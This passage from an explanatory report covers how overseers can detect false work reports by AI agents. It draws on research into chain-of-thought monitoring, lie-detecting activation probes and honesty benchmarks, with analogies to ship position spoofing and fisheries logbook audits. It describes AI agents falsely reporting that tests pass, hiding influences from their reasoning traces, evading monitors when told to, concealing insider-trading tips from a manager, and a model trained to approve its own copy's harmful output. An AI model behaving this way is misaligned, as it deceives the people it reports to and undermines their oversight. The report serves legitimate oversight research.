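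Korbak and colleagues distinguish between a model's need to reason in writing and its propensity to do so even when it doesn't need to. Nobody knows how many of the monitoring successes so far came from need and how many from habit. This matters because a later model could lose the habit without becoming worse at the task. They also acknowledge that their argument has a gap, because even on a hard task the trace might contain only the harmless part of the reasoning.

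### Does a false report need any reasoning?

The argument is weakest for the most common kind of misreporting. An agent can write "all tests pass" without any planning, so nothing in the design of a transformer forces it to write down first that the claim is false. To catch ordinary overclaims like this, overseers have to rely on the model's habit of writing down what it knows. An agent that altered a log, kept its story consistent for several days and anticipated an inspector's questions would probably have to work some of this out in writing.

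Models can also do more and more without writing down their reasoning. The AI Security Institute measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve with no reasoning trace, rating difficulty by how long people need to solve the problem. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra reached 50% reliability on problems that take people 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. If the figure is even roughly right, the model now has to write down its reasoning for far fewer mathematics problems.

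A change in design could be part of the cause. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites press reports that Astra is a "looped transformer", a design that lets a model do more reasoning before it writes anything. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, Astra uses the technique only slightly, and OpenAI thinks the effect on monitoring has been minimal.

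The evidence for the argument is good when a task does require written reasoning. OpenAI gave models a software job and told them to secretly solve an unrelated mathematics problem, then hide the answer in their code. It chose problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens (fragments of text) to solve. A monitor that looked for irrelevant mathematics in both the trace and the actions detected the secret work every time.

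But secret mathematics is unusually easy to recognise. A task may require written reasoning without requiring the agent to write anything that reveals what it is hiding. *Astra is hard to monitor* gives the example of a revolutionary who keeps a notebook that the secret police will read. The notebook is still useful for train times and the price of eggs, as long as its owner doesn't write about the revolution. Similarly, an agent that wanted to hide a failed test could use its trace to work out which files the test depends on, and a monitor would see only ordinary engineering notes.

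### Can anyone read the trace?

A monitor has to understand the trace, and this too is becoming harder. The AI Security Institute found that Astra writes in a more compressed style than earlier OpenAI models. Its raw reasoning is still generally understandable, but unclear phrases have become more common. There is also preliminary evidence that it may write less legibly late in a long task, when an agent would have the most to report. Davies and Bearman note that when OpenAI published extracts from agents' traces after one case of misconduct, it added plain-language translations.

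Many overseers never see the trace itself. Developers often withhold it, partly because competitors could train their own models on it. Developers may offer summaries instead, but in the institute's tests of Astra, up to 80% of these were missing on long simulated cyberattacks.

Readable text may also have little to do with how the model reached its answer. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) describes three faults of this kind and a test for each.

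| Fault | Test | Result that suggests the fault |
|---|---|---|
| The model had its answer early and wrote a justification for it | Remove the trace | The answer remains about as likely |
| The text carries a hidden code | Reword the trace but keep its meaning | The answer becomes much less likely |
| The model computes internally while it writes irrelevant text | Substitute a trace of the same length from another task | The answer remains about as likely |

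The score for the first test is:

Necessity = (log *p* − log *q*) / −(log *p* + log *q*)

Here *p* is the probability that the model gives its answer after writing the trace, and *q* is the probability that it gives the same answer without one. If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.01, the score is about 0.96, so the model needed the trace. If *p* and *q* are equal, the score is zero.

Liu and colleagues trained versions of a small model to have each fault, and the tests distinguished between them. This is a reasonable first check, but faults that arise in ordinary training may be subtler than deliberate ones.

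### Influences that models leave out

Researchers often test whether a trace mentions what affected an answer by slipping a misleading hint into the question. If the model follows the hint, an honest account of its reasoning should mention it. Chen and colleagues ran this test in 2025 on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and other models. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) reports that, for some kinds of hint, the models acknowledged the influence as little as 25% of the time.

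Young tested 12 models whose traces can be inspected, including DeepSeek-R1. Each multiple-choice question came with one of six kinds of hint, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. In 10,506 cases, the model chose the wrong answer the hint pointed to. Young then searched the trace and the visible answer separately for words related to the hint.

| Where the hint appeared | Share of the 10,506 cases |
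|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint in about 67% of cases, compared with about 12% for someone who read only the traces. We would expect this if the models used the trace for their own work and wrote the answer for someone else. When a trace mentioned the hint, the answer left it out 63% of the time.

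The share of cases in which a model mentioned the hint only in the trace ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash, though cut-off outputs may have raised the second figure somewhat. Where models mentioned the hint also depended on its type. When they followed a professor's opinion, they mentioned it in both the trace and the answer 58.8% of the time. When the hint involved information they shouldn't have had, such as a leaked answer key, they mentioned it only in the trace 62.7% of the time. Young suggests that training produced this difference, because mentioning the hint may look bad in an answer but still be useful in the trace. The data can't show whether any model meant to conceal the hint.

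The word search counted words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can easily appear in a long trace for reasons unrelated to the hint, and it missed paraphrases. A model that chose the hinted answer might also have made the same mistake without a hint, so some of the 11.8% may not be cases of silence. The large gap between traces and answers is probably real, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

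### How researchers measure monitorability

These hint tests measure faithfulness, which is how far a trace reflects what produced the answer. OpenAI's researchers prefer to measure monitorability, which is how well a monitor can predict something about the model's behaviour from what it reads. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. The trace is incomplete, but a monitor that can supply the missing fact can still follow it. An overseer needs the trace to include the incriminating steps but can do without many of the others.

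OpenAI uses three kinds of tests. In an intervention test, researchers change the task, for example by adding a hint, and ask the monitor whether the change influenced the model's answer. In a process test, they ask which steps the model took, such as which theorem it used in a proof. In an outcome test, they ask about a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

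The usual score, called g-mean², is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases, and one that decides by coin toss scores 0.25.

Intervention tests have to estimate how many answers a hint caused, because nobody can tell which individual answers it caused. Suppose a model picks option B in 6 of 30 attempts without a hint and in 24 of 30 with one. About 6 of those 24 answers would have happened anyway, so the hint probably caused at least 18. If the monitor reports the hint's influence in only 9 of the 24, it has found at most half of the cases it should have.

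With so few attempts, chance can look like influence. Even when a hint has no effect, the model will pick the hinted option slightly more often with the hint than without it in about half of the comparisons. Guan and colleagues originally counted these cases, which penalized the monitor for missing an influence that didn't exist. In one test, a model mostly stopped responding to the intervention late in training, which made monitorability seem to collapse. They now use 60% of the attempts to decide whether a problem shows a real effect and the other 40% to score the monitor. They report no result if fewer than a tenth of the problems qualify.

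### Current results

On these tests, monitors that can read traces still do substantially better than monitors that see only actions and final answers. But OpenAI found that Astra's traces are less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths. Much of the difference is because Astra's traces are shorter and sometimes nearly empty. When its traces are long, most of the gap disappears.

Two of the tests, one on destructive actions and one on health questions that included a patient's opinion, still showed a gap at longer lengths. The added information changed Astra's answers, but the reasons in the trace seemed independent of it. In impossible coding tasks, Sol tended to write openly that it was bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described the same kind of workaround as normal code organisation. OpenAI says this isn't necessarily deliberate concealment. In separate tests, Astra could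 sometimes evade monitors when told to.

Astra's actions, however, gave monitors more evidence than Sol's did. Some of this was a real improvement, because Astra's final answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. Some was luck for the overseer, because in one task that involved leaking confidential figures, Astra hid them in conspicuous coded comments, while Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics.

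OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading the trace. The company is considering activation probes and confessions, among other methods.

The decline isn't universal. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) tested a model that refines blocks of text instead of writing one fragment after another. It was about as monitorable as the ordinary Gemma model, though its traces were shorter. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that Beam, another new model, matched the similarly sized GLM-5.3-Flash on the process tests.

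### Necessary reasoning that still hides the influence

A trace isn't always reliable, even when the model can't do without it, as Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) show in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. They gave models medical cases that were too hard to diagnose without written reasoning. Details such as the patient's sex still influenced some of the diagnoses, but this influence almost never appeared in the traces.

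Their explanation is that a model may need the trace for one part of a task and not for another. For example, it might have to write out a conversion of laboratory values but be able to account for the patient's age in a single unwritten step. They suggest that monitoring becomes reliable only when what the monitor is looking for itself takes many steps. OpenAI's secret mathematics problems meet this condition, but a biased diagnosis doesn't. The experiments used four open models on harmless tasks, so they show that such failures are possible but not how often they occur in real misconduct.

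Even a trace that contains the right information is of little use if the monitor can't judge it. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked models to look for security flaws in code. They interfered with a model's activations and found some evidence that a reasoning step in the trace contributed to its verdict. They then asked a jury of three other models to grade the analysis, given the code, the trace, the final answer and the correct solution. The jury graded the main model's analyses correctly 42% of the time, while giving every analysis the most common grade would have been correct 53% of the time. Across three models' analyses, the jury marked only 4 of the 34 incorrect ones as incorrect.

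By contrast, when Li and colleagues studied hints from an authority, a monitor correctly identified the cases in which the hint had changed the answer, but so did a rule that used only the answer. The monitor's success therefore doesn't show whether the trace was faithful, or even whether it helped the monitor. A developer that reports a high detection rate should also report how well the monitor does without the trace.

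### Five conditions for monitoring

Davies and Bearman combine these requirements into a chain of five conditions and propose that developers publish an indicator for each. They don't discuss ships, so the middle column below is only an analogy.

| Condition for monitoring a trace | Similar condition for radio detection | Proposed indicator |
|---|---|---|
| The trace exists, and complex reasoning requires it | The ship has to use its radar | Outside access to raw traces and details of the model's design |
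| People can read it | The receiver recognises the pulses | A legibility score from 0 to 4 |
| It reflects the model's actual reasoning | The pulses come from the ship, not a decoy | Several tests of faithfulness |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | Analysts pair the detection with the right ship | The share of harmful behaviour that escapes the monitor |
| It adds to what actions already show | The detection adds to AIS and satellite images | Results with and without the trace |

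A failure early in the chain can make the later conditions irrelevant. If a model stops writing traces, for example, their legibility no longer matters. Davies and Bearman found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published some of the five indicators, but none had published them all. The companies also use different tests, so outsiders can't easily compare their models. All three have reported signs that monitoring is getting harder, although Google DeepMind still describes the traces of its Gemini 4 Argon model as legible and informative.

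### How far the principle carries over

The principle partly carries over. A model's trace reveals more than its answers to users, and secret work that requires long reasoning has so far shown up in the trace. An overseer who can read the trace should do so, because the work report leaves out much more.

But the drawbacks of hiding are less stable for a model than for a ship. Fog is as dangerous to a crew without radar as it was ten years ago, while each new generation of models may be able to do more without writing anything down. Developers' design choices can also change how much a model needs its trace. Test results for one model are therefore weak evidence about its successor, so somebody has to repeat the tests.

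A radar pulse also reveals a ship's presence whether or not the crew wants it to. An overseer reading a reasoning trace, by contrast, is interested in what the words mean. A model has to write down the steps its job requires, but it can often leave out its reasons for misreporting the result without doing the job any worse.

For work reports, this makes the trace much more useful for showing that an agent knew its report was false than for showing that it didn't. If an agent writes "two tests still fail" in its trace and then reports that all tests pass, the overseer has good evidence that the agent had the correct information when it wrote the report. If the trace never mentions the failures, the agent may have overlooked them, or it may have known about them and not needed to write them down.

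## Telling deliberate falsehood from error and outside interference

In May 2025 the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea after its AIS track had jumped onto a straight line that the ship wasn't following. A satellite image would have proved the broadcasts false, but reports attribute the accident to a counterfeit GPS signal, which would mean the crew were deceived too. An AI agent can also file a false work report without intending to deceive, if it misread a result or received a false one. To tell whether the agent lied, investigators need evidence of how the false statement arose, because more proof that it is false won't settle the question.

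### Movements no ship could make

Raymaker and colleagues searched for false positions in AIS data sent by more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. They first examined each ship separately with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving object from imperfect measurements. The filter predicts the ship's position at the time of its next report, assuming that it holds its speed and heading. When the report arrives, the filter moves its estimate part of the way towards the reported position, by an amount that depends on the expected errors in the prediction and the report. A ship travelling at 15 knots should cover about 1.4 km in three minutes, so if its next report puts it 40 km away, something is wrong with the report.

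The researchers flagged a position if it was more than 5 km from the predicted position, implied a speed above 60 knots or lay on land. The 5 km limit is generous, because GPS signals that bounce off nearby surfaces cause errors of a few hundred metres at most. The software recorded an episode only if at least 70% of the positions in a 30-minute window were anomalous, and ended the episode after two hours of normal positions.

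The search found 17,936 episodes on 2,663 vessels, and most lasted less than an hour. It would miss a ship that shifted its reported position by 3 km, or by 300 km for only ten minutes.

### Do the neighbours fail too?

A crew, a broken receiver or an outside transmitter could each produce an impossible track. Raymaker and colleagues therefore asked whether other ships' tracks had gone wrong in the same place at the same time, as they would if an outside transmitter were the cause.

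For each episode, the researchers drew a line between the ship's last normal position before it and the first normal position after it. They then found where the lines of different ships crossed and grouped crossings within about 50 km of one another, roughly the range of a transmitter on land, into 31 zones. In 13 zones, outside evidence such as incident reports supports interference. Another nine lacked such evidence but showed distinctive patterns, such as many ships jumping in the same direction at once. The researchers count these 22 zones as strong evidence of interference and the other nine as suggestive.

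The zones had a median of 30 flag states and five vessel types among their ships. If the crews had faked these tracks together, operators in about 30 jurisdictions would have had to adopt the same trick at the same time. That is very unlikely, so the test clears most of these crews of lying about their positions.

Nobody knows how often the method is wrong, because no record exists of which ships truly suffered interference. As a partial check, the researchers ran the method on 22 busy ports with no reported interference. It flagged less than 1% of vessels in each.

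Winkel and colleagues set a stricter condition on where the ships appear to go. At least two ships must jump from an area about 10 km in radius to positions within about 10 metres of each other. Receivers that lock onto the same counterfeit signal should compute almost the same position, so such close agreement is hard to explain by chance. The method still repeatedly flagged ships around Amsterdam that had probably suffered no interference. One reason seems to be a data error that makes ships appear to jump back to the port they left. When several ships from one port have this error, they meet the condition. Winkel and colleagues call their conclusions hypotheses because they have only AIS data.

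The two methods would probably disagree about an event in the Gulf of Mexico on 31 December 2024, when almost 200 vessels appeared to jump due north, south, east or west, some across thousands of kilometres. Raymaker and colleagues list this as newly discovered interference, but Winkel and colleagues discard jumps along a single axis because an error in one coordinate could cause them. The event also appears in a separate US government feed, so a fault at one data company is an unlikely cause. A variety of flags is evidence only against a conspiracy, since ships from 30 countries can still share a fault in their equipment or in the way receivers decode their messages.

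### Ships that fail alone

Data from nearby devices that aren't on ships can also help distinguish interference from deliberate falsehood. Bergman's *AIS ship tracking data shows false vessel tracks circling above Point Reyes* describes oil terminals on the Chinese coast where ships' reported positions formed rings. The same rings appeared on a public map of fitness tracker data. The people wearing the trackers had no part in any deception by ships, so something must have been disrupting GPS itself.

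Other ships broadcast positions that showed them circling Point Reyes in California while they were thousands of miles away. One was the *Princess Janice*, a crew boat serving oil platforms off Nigeria, whose false track lasted two weeks. The satellites that picked up its signals could all have received them only if the boat was still near the Nigerian coast. Bergman found similar tracks from ships in nine locations. No single transmitter on land could reach all nine, and most nearby vessels weren't affected. One explanation is a malfunction in the ships' AIS equipment, but Bergman leaves the question open.

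When one ship reports false positions while those nearby report normally, its crew isn't necessarily lying. Raymaker and colleagues class such cases as "self-spoofed or faulty" and need further evidence before they suspect the crew. They had such evidence for the *Hyperion*, a tanker that several governments sanctioned in 2025 for carrying Russian oil. It reported positions inland near Vladivostok while other ships in the same corridor reported normally, and the false positions coincided with its approaches to port. A ship can also suffer outside interference and falsify its own track, as the *Skipper* did within hours.

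### Copies of one model

Overseers of AI agents can use the shared-cause test when they suspect a broken tool. Suppose a company gives the same testing tool to agents built on models from four developers, and all four agents report success on a program that fails. A fault in the tool is more likely than four separate attempts to mislead. But this evidence is weaker than the evidence from 30 flag states, because the developers may have trained similar habits into their models.

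The test fails when the agents are copies of one model, because copies have the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model responds. If a hundred copies all report a test run that never happened, they may share a blind spot, or they may share a disposition to report success whatever happened. Copies can tell the same lie without exchanging a message, whereas thirty crews would have to coordinate.

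A second copy's approval is poor corroboration because a model may wrongly approve what its own copy wrote. Researchers at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, built a model that does this. According to their *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), it judged the safety of other models' answers accurately in nearly all cases. But when it saw a transcript in which a copy of itself had helped with biological weapons, it always declared the transcript safe, although no label identified the writer. The researchers trained this behaviour on purpose, so the example does not show how common it is.

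Chance can also produce a false report. A model gives each possible next fragment of text a score, and the software usually picks among them partly at random. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, showed two models an equipment log with seven warnings and asked whether it recorded more than five. The sampling settings often excluded the false answer. When they didn't, about one in five sampled answers was false, even when the model had scored the true answer higher. A single false report may therefore be due to chance, which an overseer can check by rerunning the last step many times.

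### False inputs from outside

An overseer can use the tool log to trace a falsehood to a broken tool or a web page with planted information, then replace the false result with a correct one and rerun the job.

| Comparison | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The same agent repeats the last step | Only an occasional run gives the false report | Chance in choosing the text |
| Models from different developers get the same inputs | Most give the same false report | A bad input or a broken tool |
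| The same model gets a corrected input | The false report disappears | The original input misled it |
| Copies of one model get the same inputs | All give the same false report | A bad input, a shared error or a shared disposition |

A planted page can also contain instructions, for example to leave a failed test out of the report. The agent may then have the right information and deliberately misreport it, but at someone else's direction.

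Such instructions can make a large difference. Shkolnikov had the models play an automated trader that buys shares on an illegal tip and then reports to its manager. Some versions gave the trader a goal and a reason to hide the tip. Others also told it how to hide the tip, by describing the trade as the result of public analysis. Adding this method raised the preference for concealment by about 48 percentage points in Gemma 4 26B and 24 in Qwen 3.6 27B. An overseer should check whether a deceptive plan was in the model's inputs before blaming the model for it.

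### Answers with and without pressure

If a report is still false after the input is corrected, the next step is to check whether the model had the right information. Honesty benchmarks do this by asking for the same fact with and without a reason to lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,500 such tests. One concerns the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. A pressure prompt gives the model a task that a false figure would help with. Separately, the researchers ask the model neutral questions about the same fact several times, and treat a consistent answer as the model's belief.

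By this definition, a model lies if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief. If it wrongly believes the rate was 9% and says so under pressure, it is inaccurate but honest. The benchmark doesn't count a lie if the model gives inconsistent answers when asked neutrally or avoids the question under pressure.

Among ten models in the original results, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but tended to be less honest. Those models are now old, but models still differ widely. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gave honesty scores of about 45% for Code World Model and 88.3% for gpt-oss-120b.

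The method is better at comparing models than at judging a single answer. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, their verdicts matched the automated ones 86.4% of the time, so about one in seven differed. A model's answers can also change because it is unreliable, and the survey *AI Deception* (2025) warns that inconsistent performance is not in itself deception.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) raises the more basic objection that a model may treat the pressure prompt as fiction. In one MASK scenario, the model is a secret service agent, and the President asks it about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered falsely, but it also described its own posture and expression, as a novelist would. When the researchers asked it who had probably written prompts like these, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

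A prompt may also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think it more likely that the prompt had changed Gemini's belief about its identity than that Gemini was lying.

It is also unclear how well these short exchanges predict behavior in longer tasks. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared the MASK scores of 12 models with how often each won as the impostor in a hidden-identity game. It found no statistically significant link, but 12 models are too few to rule one out, and winning measures skill at deception more than willingness to deceive. Still, a high MASK score doesn't guarantee honest work reports. MASK also counts only false statements, and agents often mislead by leaving something out.

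### Changing what the reader knows

A more direct test of intent is to change what there is to gain from misleading the reader and see whether the false report changes too. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, but then goes out to play. The dog may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it, that suggests a learned habit rather than an attempt to influence what the owner thinks.

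Shkolnikov ran a test of this kind on the simulated trader. In one version, the manager knew nothing about the source of the trade. In the other, the manager had already seen the message containing the tip, so a denial could not deceive him or her. Shkolnikov then asked the models whether they had received inside information and measured how strongly they favoured the false answer.

Gemma preferred concealment 33 percentage points more often when the manager didn't know, and Qwen 13 points more often. So what the reader knows affects what these models prefer to say. But the effect depended heavily on the question's wording. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with a positive framing, and only 8 points and 1 point with a negative one, so a test with a single wording could have found a large effect or almost none.

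The results for money were harder to interpret. Telling the trader to maximise returns made concealment more likely, even in versions where concealment would lose the gains. A trader seeking to maximise returns should have become more open in those versions, but checks suggested that the models hadn't properly understood who would gain or lose.

An overseer could run a similar experiment on work reports. It would start with a job whose tool log ends with a failed test, and the agent would write only the final message, many times. In half the runs, the overseer would tell the agent that the reader will see the log, and in the other half that the reader will see only the message. The work is identical in both cases, so more careful work can't explain a difference in the reports. If false reports are much more common when the agent is told that the reader won't see the log, they are strategic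 in the sense used here.

The remedy for misleading output depends on whether the model produced it deliberately. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) recommends changing the training signals when the output is only a side effect of training. If the model chooses misleading output to advance an objective, developers also have to constrain the model's objectives and limit what it knows about its situation.

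Asking an agent afterwards why it made a false report is a poor way to tell whether the falsehood was deliberate. Shkolnikov told models to secretly choose one of ten options and reply only "DONE". Every run was identical at that point, so no run could hold a choice that differed from the others. Yet when the models were later asked what they had chosen, their answers were spread across the ten options. An agent's explanation of a false report may likewise be composed in response to the question.

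### Reading a model's activations

Activation probes look for signs of lying in a model's internal numbers. To build a simple one, researchers run the model on many statements that they have labelled as lies or honest, and save its activations at one layer. They then fit a formula that separates the two groups:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights, *b* is a constant, and *p* is the estimated probability of a lie. Fitting adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* is high for most lies and low for most honest statements.

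In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained larger probes, which read several layers at once, on about 153,000 examples. They tested the probes on agents that had an ordinary job and secret instructions to do something harmful. After each step, they inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no".

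The best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful step scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one, so guessing would give 50%. The best monitor that read only the agent's actions reached 97.7%. The gap was wider when false alarms were limited to 1%. On the largest Qwen model, the best probe then caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3. The researchers set each threshold on the test data, so results on new data might be somewhat worse.

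Probes can also detect a lie when the text contains no clue. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company and to deny doing so. Another model could truthfully give the same denial, so a reader could not tell from the text which model was lying. A probe caught 94% of the false denials with 2% false alarms.

The researchers trained the same model to behave normally for users of the free service. When those users asked about the hidden goal, the model still denied having one, but the probe flagged only 2% of the denials, no more than its false alarm rate. The researchers suggest that the model may "believe" it has no such goal when it is serving free users. If so, finding no sign of lying in one setting doesn't show that a model is honest in another.

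### How researchers decide that a model lied

These scores depend on the labels, and nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes something: the fact appears in the conversation, for instance as a tool result; the model states it consistently when it has no reason to lie; or its training required it to learn the fact. The first kind suits work reports best, because the tool log often contains the result that the agent misreported.

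A model trained to say something false may not be lying. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) give the example of a model trained to say that the sky is green, which might come to believe this or learn to say it as a reflex. They examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that most held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

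They therefore trained 13 models of their own and looked for the hidden belief in the reasoning traces. One kind believed that the user was female but denied knowing the user's gender. To check that this belief affected its other answers, they gave it tasks such as translating "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb ending depends on the speaker's gender.

On these models, three detectors that had done well on instructed lies did much worse. Their median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5. A judge that read the reasoning traces scored 0.82, but that score overstates its accuracy because the researchers had kept only lies that showed in the traces.

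Hollinsworth and colleagues later did better on seven of the same kinds of model. They also tested a cloud-company model of their own, and across all eight models their probe's AUROC was above 90% on five and 63% on the worst. But a much simpler measure, the probabilities the model assigned to admitting and denying a lie, did about as well in the median case.

The source of the lies also matters. The eight earlier probes in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) differed most in their training data. Some had learned from plain true and false statements, and others from models that researchers had told to lie. Overseers care most about lies that nobody asked for, and *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) suggests that these are harder to find. Its detector scored between 0.90 and 1.00 on instructed deception, but only 0.53 to 0.72 on spontaneous deception,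 where 0.5 is again guessing. The models in that study were fairly old, and newer probes may do better. Until someone tests them on spontaneous lies in work reports, the scores above 98% are a poor guide to how well they would catch such lies.

### What a probe's alarm is worth

A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many deceptive runs in practice, because AUROC averages over every threshold, including ones with far too many false alarms. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979. With its threshold set to allow false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%.

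Even a 2% false alarm rate per turn is high for an agent that works for a long time. If false alarms were independent, an honest run of 50 turns would have about a 64% chance of at least one. Small mistakes in setting a threshold matter too. Cooney and colleagues found one in the published code for an earlier probe, which had reportedly caught at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms. After they corrected it, the share of lies caught was 73.2%.

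It also matters whose activations a probe reads. *AgentDecept* tested its probe on runs by Gemini, but the probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed the transcripts. This can help spot text that looks deceptive, but it can't show what Gemini internally represented as true when it wrote the text. An overseer would need Gemini's own activations for that, and Gemini's customers don't have access to them.

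The probes that Hollinsworth and colleagues built are designed to detect only statements that the model believes to be false, not true statements that mislead. If an agent accurately lists the files it inspected but doesn't mention the 85 it skipped, its report contains no lie for the probes to detect.

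## Making honest reports pay through audits, penalties and rewards

The checks described so far find false reports that somebody has already written. An authority can also try to make writing them a bad bet. Economists have worked on this problem since Gary Becker's study of crime and punishment in 1968, and the basic condition is short:

*a* × *d* × *F* > *G*

Here *a* is the probability that the authority audits a report, *d* is the probability that an audit detects a false one, *F* is the penalty and *G* is what the reporter gains from the falsehood. Suppose a crew gains $50,000 by falsifying the record of a trip, and the authority audits 10% of trips and detects 90% of the false records it audits. The crew then has a 9% chance of getting caught, so the penalty has to exceed $50,000 / 0.09, or about $556,000. If the crew also has to give up the $50,000 when caught, the minimum penalty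 drops to about $506,000.

If the authority halves the audit rate, it has to double the penalty, which soon becomes more than many owners can pay. If a boat's owner could pay at most $300,000, the authority would have to audit about 19% of trips. Large penalties also make mistakes expensive. If audits wrongly condemn 2% of honest records, a $556,000 fine costs an honest crew about $1,100 per trip on average.

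Even perfect detection deters nobody if there is no penalty. Many fishing boats that switch off AIS are in roughly this position. The European rule that keeps a boat in port until its VMS tracker works is a kind of penalty, because the boat loses fishing days.

### Auditing logbooks with cameras

British Columbia's hook-and-line and trap fishery for groundfish (fish that live near the seabed, such as halibut and rockfish) has run a large audit of self-reports since 2006. Each boat has a quota for each main species. A boat that targets halibut also catches rockfish and needs quota for those too, so its crew has a reason to leave some rockfish out of the logbook or throw them overboard before anyone on shore counts them.

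*Independent Validation of the Accuracy of Yelloweye Rockfish Catch Estimates* (Stanley, Olsen and Fedoruk, 2009) describes how the audit works. The crew logs the number of fish of each species in every haul, including those it throws back. Cameras film all the hauls. When the boat returns, independent contractors weigh the catch and count the fish of certain species. Within two weeks, reviewers pick 10% of the trip's hauls at random, count the fish in the footage and compare their counts with the logbook.

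If a crew leaves rockfish out of the logbook, the logbook may not match the video. If it records them accurately but then dumps them, the count at the dock will be lower than the logbook figure. *Validation of Catch Estimates for Select Species* (Gravelle, 2015) reports that reviewers also check the time and place of every haul against satellite positions and winch sensors.

Reviewing 10% of hauls is very different from auditing 10% of trips. Nearly every trip gets some review (two hauls on a trip with 20), and the crew has to finish its logbook before it can know which hauls the reviewers will pick.

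| Hauls with false entries, out of 20 | Chance that reviewers pick at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 20 | 100% |

A single false entry will probably escape, but a habit of false entries probably won't.

Honest crews miscount too, so the audit allows for some error. Gravelle gives the scale on which reviewers score each comparison.

| Score | Difference, if fewer than 30 fish | Difference, if 30 or more |
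|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0–2% |
| 9 | 1–3 fish | 2–10% |
| 8 | 4–6 fish | 10–20% |
| 7 | 7–9 fish | 20–30% |
| 5 | 10–12 fish | 30–40% |
| 3 | 13–15 fish | 40–50% |
| 0 | More than 15 fish | More than 50% |

If the scores are high enough, the logbook becomes the official record for the whole trip, including the 90% of hauls that nobody reviewed. If they are too low, the case may go to a government review board, which also considers the boat's past scores. The board can give a warning or correct the logbook. It can also order a review of all the footage or make the boat carry a human observer on later trips, both at the owner's expense. In some cases it can recommend legal action.

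The usual penalty is the cost of closer checking. *Catch Accounting using Integrated Monitoring and an Audit Approach* (Stebbins, 2011), a presentation by the company that did the monitoring, reports that the audit cost about 200 Canadian dollars per day at sea, or 3% of the value of the catch. Reviewing all the footage would have raised this cost by about 150%, and using observers by about 300%. At those rates, a full review of a ten-day trip costs the owner about $3,000 extra, and an observer on the next ten-day trip adds about $6,000.

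These sums are tiny next to $556,000, but a crew also gains little by hiding a few fish. If a crew saves $450 in quota by not reporting some rockfish, a $9,000 penalty deters it as long as the chance of getting caught is above 5%.

### Did the logbooks become accurate?

Most crews passed their audits after a first year of adjustment. Stanley and colleagues studied yelloweye rockfish in the year to March 2009 and found that the logbooks agreed overall with the video of the reviewed hauls and with the dock counts. An evaluation by the Canadian fisheries department found that catches no longer exceeded the quotas, according to EDF's factsheet *Catch Shares & Monitoring Systems* (2011). EDF is an environmental group that promotes such quotas.

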